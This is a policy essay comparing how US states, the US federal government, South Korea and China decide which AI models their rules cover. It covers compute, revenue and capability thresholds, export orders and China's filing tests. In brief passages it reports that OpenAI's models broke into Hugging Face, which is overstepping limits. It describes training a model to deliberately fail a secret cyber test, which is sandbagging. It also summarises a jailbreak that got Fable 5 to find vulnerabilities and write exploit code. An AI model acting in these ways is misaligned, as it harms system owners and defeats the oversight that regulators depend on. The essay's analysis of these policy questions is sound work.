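When the bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September, its supporters had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They had raised the revenue condition, which the committee had added at $100 million, to $500 million. They had also removed coverage of models under the compute line, the attorney general's power to make regulations, and the duty to report on dangerous smaller developers.

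Of these changes, the loss of that report seems the hardest to justify. It would have imposed nothing on companies directly, because the attorney general could only propose a rule. Legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that small developers might become dangerous, but they gave nobody the specific job of telling them when that happens. The one remnant is in the employee protections, which cover warnings about any foundation model. They apply only at companies that have trained a frontier model or started training one, so employees of a firm that makes only small models aren't protected.

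### New York's clause on distilled models

New York first addressed the problem of small models with a clause on distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from such a model counted too, if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The developer also had to have spent over $100 million on compute in total.

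The smaller model in the earlier example has an official total of 6 × 10^24 operations, far below California's threshold, and its teacher took 10^26. At 2023 prices, the smaller model's compute would have cost about $6 million, so the original RAISE Act would have covered it if the teacher had cost more than $100 million and the developer had spent enough overall. At half those prices, it would have cost $3 million and the Act would not have covered it. A dollar floor excludes more models as computing gets cheaper. That may be sensible for large models, but it works badly for distilled ones, because they are dangerous when they are cheap to train.

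Another weakness of the distillation clause is that a developer may not know how its teacher model was trained. If the developer collected the teacher's answers from the public internet, it may not know which model produced them. Still, the clause took account of a model's origins, which a count of the operations used to train the model itself leaves out almost entirely.

In March 2026, New York removed the clause and the $100 million cost floor and adopted California's definition of a frontier model (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The heavier duties now apply at $500 million in annual revenue. Companies gain a single standard across two large states. The drawback, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, is that two models with the same capabilities may fall under different rules, because distillation and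 other ways of shrinking a model can preserve much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

### Illinois and Michigan

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law's scope is almost identical to California's. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signature, has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the same list of later training to include.

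That text also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and a state agency to publish a list of those that have filed. The list would show outsiders which companies regard themselves as covered. California has no such list, and the EU's list covers models rather than companies.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), as introduced, defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $5 million on computing for one foundation model and at least $100 million on computing for one or more models in the past 12 months. It sets no threshold for the number of operations or for revenue. The bill values computing at the market price of American cloud services at the time, so a company that owns its chips can't report a lower cost.

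DeepSeek-V3 would have narrowly met the $5 million condition. DeepSeek estimated that the model's final training cost about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. Whether DeepSeek would qualify depends on its total spending on models over the year, but the $5.6 million covers only one model's final training. A company that spent $100 million on twenty medium-sized models would qualify without coming close to 10^26 operations on any of them. The bill's safety protocol would cover all of the company's foundation models, except any it could explain leaving out because they pose limited risk.

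Representative Sarah Lightner introduced the bill in June 2025, and it has since moved between House committees. The latest action recorded in LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) is a referral to the Committee on Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026. The bill has not become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from October, lists only California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier legislation.

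### South Korea's further conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details. The Act imposes safety duties on "high-performance AI". According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the decree's compute condition is a cumulative training total of at least 10^26 floating-point operations.

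In South Korea, a system over the compute line must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The technology condition should exclude older models as technology advances, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train. The risk condition could exclude a large model with no dangerous skills. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so a developer can't be sure from its training records whether its model qualifies.

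Unlike designation in the EU, these conditions can only remove models above the compute line, so a dangerous model below that line never qualifies as high-performance AI. It might still come under the Act's separate rules for "high-impact AI", which depend on how people use a system. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both groups.

South Korea's safety obligations for frontier AI took effect after the EU's, which had applied since the previous August, but officials called them a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Korean rules were expected to have little immediate effect. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* noted that their compute line was ten times higher than the EU's and predicted that very few models would ever meet it.

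At least one model seems to have met the compute condition before the Act came into force. Maldonado names Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. But Grok 3 is now nearly two years old and probably no longer uses cutting-edge technology, so its more capable successors are more likely to qualify. Whether any of them does also depends on how the Ministry of Science and ICT interprets the two conditions that have no numerical threshold.

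### Regulating the company instead of the model

The American states use a company's revenue only to decide how much a frontier developer must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law's coverage to depend first on the company itself. Their sample text covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the exact figure open and would also consider a condition based only on compute spending.

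They have three main arguments against starting with the model. First, training compute has become a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also do better when they have more time to reason, and training totals don't include the compute used for that.

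Their second argument is that total training compute is becoming hard to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear whether all its later computing counts as training. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that needs too little compute to qualify. Legislators could decide each of these cases, but states may decide them differently, and companies would have a reason to look for the answer that keeps their total below the line.

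The third argument is that rules for individual models could miss risks that no single model creates. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine a highly autonomous model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject using a direct test for dangerous properties as the trigger, because companies could stay outside the law by not finding any, and so would have a reason not to look. They compare AI developers to banks and insurers, which American law regulates largely as companies because their products change quickly. A bank's bad practices can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later.

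Spending and revenue thresholds can miss dangerous models from small companies. A firm with $20 million in revenue could download an open-weight model, train it further on data about pathogens and publish the result. It would be far below the thresholds of $1 billion in spending and $500 million in revenue, and if it used only 10^23 operations, it would probably not be a frontier developer in California either. The original developer might have to assess its own model and publish a summary, but it couldn't recall the copies. Exempting small firms may help competition, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says of high compute thresholds, but the exemption applies whether or not a firm's model is safe.

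Ball and Ramakrishnan would presumably base their reply on what they think regulation can achieve now. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and they want the government to learn about new risks from the companies that will encounter them first. They don't claim that all rules should be entity-based.

This is a good argument for disclosure rules. If a capability appears first at a large company and reaches small ones a year later, reports from the large company give everyone else a warning. It is a much weaker argument for rules meant to prevent harm, because by the time the capability is cheap to build, the law won't cover most of those who have it. Spending seems a better criterion than revenue for identifying frontier developers, since it would catch a start-up with $3 billion from investors and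 no sales.

### How each law can change its line

| Rule | Compute condition | Other conditions | How the criteria can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | New legislation, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | New legislation; a state office can make rules under the Act |
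| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | New legislation, after a yearly agency report from 2029 |
| Michigan, HB 4668 (not enacted) | None | At least $5 million of compute on one model and $100 million in 12 months | New legislation; the bill has no review clause |
| South Korea, Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 operations | Cutting-edge technology and significant risk | The government can amend the decree |

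South Korea can change its compute line most easily, because the number is in the decree rather than the Act. New York has let a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, but an agency ordinarily can't use that power to replace a number set by statute. The threshold in Michigan's bill would adjust partly by itself, as SB 1047's would have, because $100 million buys more operations as computing gets cheaper.

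California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The aim is to keep the law focused on models at the frontier and on well-resourced companies, so the review could easily lead to a higher compute threshold. Recommending that the law cover small companies behind the frontier would go against the department's instructions.

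The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the criteria are, and whether outsiders can check them. With a capability test, developers would find it hard to tell before training whether the law will apply. Compute and revenue are simple criteria that are easy to predict, and auditors can at least check revenue. The department may therefore recommend different thresholds, but it is unlikely to recommend a different kind of criterion.

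## The US federal government: a classified cyber test and case-by-case orders

Unlike California, the federal government no longer has a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sorts models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides how high a model must score. Agencies had until 1 August to build the test. By then, officials had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

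### Covered frontier models

Under Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.

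The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't otherwise define a covered frontier model. The order contains no compute threshold, no revenue condition and no list of factors like the EU's Annex XIII. It keeps only cyberattack from the dangerous capabilities named in President Biden's 2023 order, and the threshold is secret. If the test is reliable, though, it has an advantage over a compute threshold because it can catch a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers.

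A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days are measured back from the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. A company that planned to release a model to electricity firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November could give the government access from 1 September, two months before public release.

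All of this is voluntary. The developer of a covered frontier model doesn't have to write a safety framework or report incidents, and the order sets no fine for refusing to give access. The label also affects who can use a model for defence, because section 2 asks CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered frontier models where appropriate.

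Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none. But this disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which it used ten days later.

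The Congressional Research Service thinks the early access could help the government find vulnerabilities and possible abuses before release. It also sees gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework around the deadline. Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits (cited in Fortune, 2026). On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. Those present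 included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, relying on several unnamed people who knew what officials had said at the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

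According to those sources, during the 30-day review the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions.

If this account is right, the framework covers fewer models than the order would suggest. The order's only criterion is cyber capability, so it could include a model that is well behind the leaders but able to break into a hospital's network. The framework would probably exclude that model because it isn't state of the art. It would also exclude any open-weight model with the same ability, even a state-of-the-art one. If the aim is to catch problems before release, the case for covering open-weight models is stronger, because nobody can recall them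 afterwards. The administration may have excluded them for reasons of industrial policy, to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese ones spread freely.

Reviewing models shortly before release also does little about what they do inside the company. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a 30-day review of a nearly finished model could easily have started too late to prevent this. Five Democratic senators cited the break-in in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff and colleagues, 2026), which asked the administration to explain how it decides on restrictions.

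Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the freedom of information law on 7 August and later sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

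On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower version of the request. The official index of these records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". One of the exemptions the government relied on protects classified information, so at least part of the framework is probably classified, although the order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the framework's legal basis. The office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

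### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict an earlier Mythos model in April.

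On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

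Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

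The letter didn't explain what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the government seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later added that the information came from a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

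Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders have no government evidence to compare it with. But if the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from models the government had not restricted.

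Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in Commerce that tests AI models. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review because the law didn't require one. His reported answers included no score or threshold.

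The formal criterion was therefore the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. In practice, officials seem to have acted because the models had strong cyber capabilities and their safeguards were in doubt. An apparent weakness in Fable 5's safeguards led to the restriction, and better safeguards helped to end it. In the EU, by contrast, safeguards do not affect whether a model belongs in the strictest class.

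### Restoration on 1 July

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

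Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

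Lutnick wrote publicly that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by Paubox. The order had disclaimed any preclearance requirement less than a month earlier.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law normally covers things that leave the country, or technology revealed to a foreigner inside it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's source code or its weights (trained parameters).

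Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this exchange is legally a "release" of technology. Under a 2016 rule, merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. According to Mayer Brown, companies have also relied on three Commerce advisory opinions to the same effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

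Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign developers can use a model's answers for distillation, so access may eventually give away some of the underlying technology. The essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations still don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the US as an export.

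Section 744.22 is also a poor match for the order, because it is about military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using the provision so broadly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

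The government's leverage also depended on Anthropic's inability to tell which customers were foreign. Export law let the government restrict foreigners' access, and Anthropic had to shut down access worldwide to comply. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. The company had planned a general release, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners, all approved by the government.

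OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, below its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still thought benchmark thresholds couldn't capture every possible use of the model, and gave this as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

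The limits also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which people could already use. The limits therefore seem too broad, although OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber capabilities for all three new models when they had more time to reason.

OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It agreed to the request because it saw this as the best route to a wider release. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead on 8 July, Axios reported, and the models launched the next day. Later that month, Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

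Since all of this happened before the classified benchmark was due, it tells other developers little about where the NSA has set its threshold.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The federal government had earlier taken almost the opposite approach. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule on AI chips and model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the model was open-weight.

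Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown describes the announcement as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, because they never received the model's weights. It would have mattered if Anthropic had wanted to send a copy of the model to a data centre abroad.

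| Measure | How it picks out models | Who decides | Consequence | Criterion public in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 export rule (rescinded) | More than 10^26 training operations and unpublished weights | The developer counts | Licence to export the weights | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | The NSA's director sets the threshold | Voluntary early access for the government | Only that it concerns cyber capabilities |
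| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Secretary | Licence before any foreign national can use them | No |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | Officials saw a preview of the new models | Officials, with OpenAI's agreement | Release to approved partners first | No |

A developer could have told from its training plans whether the 2025 rule applied, but it could not have foreseen the letter of 12 June.

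Neither the 2025 rule nor the reported framework restricts open-weight models. Existing export regulations may make that hard to change because, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, they already exempt widely disseminated software.

### Whether the test should be secret

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but secrecy makes the scores much harder to manipulate. A developer that knows the questions can train a model on them, and the score is then a poor measure of the model's wider abilities. Companies usually do this to raise their scores, but with the NSA's test a developer might have more reason to lower them, because a model below the threshold could reach customers sooner. It could train the model to fail the test's exercises while leaving it able to do similar things elsewhere. The questions may also contain unpatched software flaws or hints about what the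 NSA itself can do, which would be another reason to keep them secret.

This argument supports keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish which kinds of skill it tests, who makes the decision and how a company can object without revealing the exercises, just as a driving examiner can publish what a driver has to be able to do while keeping the test route secret.

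The largest developers edited a draft of the framework, so it isn't secret from everyone. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours established companies, and reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Open-source developers may not lose much if the framework does exclude open models. A small company with a closed model is worse off, because it may have to plan a release without knowing whether the framework covers the model. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the text (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

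Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because researchers outside government can't check whether the test ranks models correctly or whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold. The five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which is the central question in the Fable 5 case. The EU's Act at least gives companies a written procedure for objecting.

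### The case for and against official discretion

The main advantage of letting officials decide is speed. Commerce acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and a compute threshold would not have helped, because the concern came from something discovered about the model's safeguards after it was trained. Officials can also respond to a dangerous model that no rule anticipated.

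Even critics of this approach think the government should have some power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress give presidents a clear power to restrict models temporarily. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

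The think tank objects to the lack of limits. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give a political party early access as a "trusted partner". It points to the administration's wider dispute with Anthropic, in which the Pentagon has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The public record doesn't show that politics drove the June order, but without published criteria, officials would find it hard to prove that it didn't.

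Critics on the right have made a similar complaint. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June executive order a de facto licensing system that was not really voluntary. Kessler's testimony supports this view. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company didn't come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company can still legally decline to share its model, but few would want to risk the consequences after what happened to Anthropic.

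The senators also warned that businesses and allied governments would avoid American models if access could disappear without notice. They mentioned that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of lasting harm. But the worry is reasonable, because a hospital that builds its security around Fable 5 needs to know it won't suddenly lose access.

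Officials could keep most of the speed of case-by-case orders with much less secrecy by restricting a model at once and publishing their reasons within a few weeks, without the details of any attack. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce has identified the technical features that concern it, it could list them in a temporary category that already exists in the export regulations. Other developers would then know what to test for before a release.

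### A test of one kind of risk

The order's benchmark only measures cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Biden's order had wider concerns, and the Congressional Research Service describes the move away from them as part of a shift from AI safety towards security.

Cyber is a practical place to begin because the NSA knows the subject well and testers can often check automatically whether a model has broken into a system. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pathogen. The framework's reported reference to "national security risks" might let officials consider other dangers, but without a definition, a developer of biology models can't tell whether it should come forward.

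## China's domestic rules: public influence and type of use

China's rules cover an AI service if it could influence the public. China also has AI models tested before release, but the test comes after a service is already covered, and it mostly examines what the model writes. Under the American order, a high score on a hacking test makes a model a covered frontier model.

### The trigger in the 2023 interim measures

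Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires anyone who provides a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the authorities.

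The wording goes back to older rules on online media. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the country's internet regulator, issued *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*, a regulation on new technology in online news. It based the level of assessment on a technology's influence on news and public opinion, its capacity for social mobilisation and the resulting risk from its content. A 2018 regulation extended the idea to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and any other online service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to take specific action.

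The regulator includes chatbots on that list and treats them like broadcasters, presumably because a chatbot can give millions of people the same answer to a political question, even though each user talks to it in private.

The interim measures don't define either half of the phrase or set a minimum number of users, parameters or training operations. Some accounts of Chinese policy describe special treatment for models with huge parameter scales and many users, but that wording doesn't come from the measures.

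### What a developer does before release

In practice, a Chinese developer needs a filing (*bei'an*) before it can launch, so the filing works much like a licence, although the Chinese word suggests merely putting something on record. The law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* calls the security assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. App stores help to enforce the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because the apps lacked the necessary permits.

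Since November 2025, developers have had a national standard to work from, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued to support filing and testing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu were among the organisations that drafted it. For a new chatbot, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer samples each source of training data. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use that source, and it has to filter the rest.
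2. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and several banks of test questions.
3. It tests the model. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks listed in the standard.
4. It submits the results to the CAC through the regulator's provincial office, and officials run their own checks.
5. Once the filing is accepted, it can launch the service. It then has to keep monitoring the model, update the questions at least monthly and repeat its assessment after important changes to the model.

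The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions. The standard also sets a minimum for each risk, which shows what the test is mainly looking for:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
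| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All groups | 31 | | 1,130 |

The developer can divide the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't train its model to avoid every sensitive subject.

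None of the 31 risks is an ability to find software flaws or help make a biological weapon. An official could perhaps fail an answer that gave instructions for making a pathogen, because one of the risks is endangering national security. But the pass mark suits a test of content better than a test of whether a model can help make weapons. A model asked all 2,000 questions could give 200 bad answers and still pass. That may be tolerable for answers that are biased or infringe copyright, but a single set of working instructions for a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

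Officials can ask many more questions than the minimum. 深圳新闻网's *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026) reports that a joint laboratory in Guangdong province has built a set of about a million questions. The laboratory's system covers companies' self-assessments, the checks at filing, and inspections after launch.

### What the trigger selects

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks, and only lets its own engineers use it. The company wouldn't need to file the model in China. In California, the model would be over the compute threshold, and if the company had enough revenue, it would have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The company could even sell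 access abroad and remain exempt in China, as long as it didn't offer the service to anyone in mainland China.

Now take a companion chatbot built on a small model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the EU's usual threshold for treating a model as general-purpose, and less than a five-thousandth of the American states' threshold. The chatbot might be poor at mathematics and useless for hacking, but if millions of people discuss the news with it, it clearly has the capacity to influence public opinion, so its provider has to go through the whole process.

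The trigger depends on potential influence, so a chatbot that is open to everyone can qualify on its first day with ten users. A December 2025 draft on human-like AI uses actual reach instead. According to heise's *China wants to strictly regulate anthropomorphic AI*, it covers services that imitate human personality and have more than a million registered users or more than 100,000 active users a month. Again, a provider could meet either threshold with a very weak model.

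The interim measures cover services offered through programmable interfaces, which let other companies build a model into their products, but only if the service is offered "to the public". The text doesn't make clear whether a model sold only to a few banks qualifies. The measures also don't mention releasing a model's weights. A company that published an open-weight model but ran no service could argue that it was exempt, while another company that turned the model into a public chatbot would have to file. That seems backwards if the concern is dangerous capability, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

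This class is also much larger than the class of frontier models in American law. More than 700 generative AI models were registered with the CAC by the end of 2025, according to the business publication China Briefing, and 195 models from Guangdong had been filed by October 2026. At one event that month, 31 companies in the province received certificates. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

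Regulating models by their reach makes sense for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users. But reach is a poor measure of the harm one skilled attacker could do with a model, since the attacker needs only one account.

### Grading by use

The interim measures called for rules "by type and grade", and Chinese officials have since worked on defining the grades. The main body involved is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

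The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a guidance document, came close to setting a capability threshold. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a proposal to require filing for AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as for those used in specific industries. The proposal gave no number, and it's unclear whether "computing capacity" meant training compute. Still, such a rule could have covered the network-hacking model that the interim measures don't.

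Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025, grades risk by how people use an AI system and how intelligent it is. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels and three factors, including the scale of the application. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the framework isn't binding and that regulators of individual sectors are supposed to adapt the grades to their own fields. A health regulator and a transport regulator might therefore grade similar systems differently.

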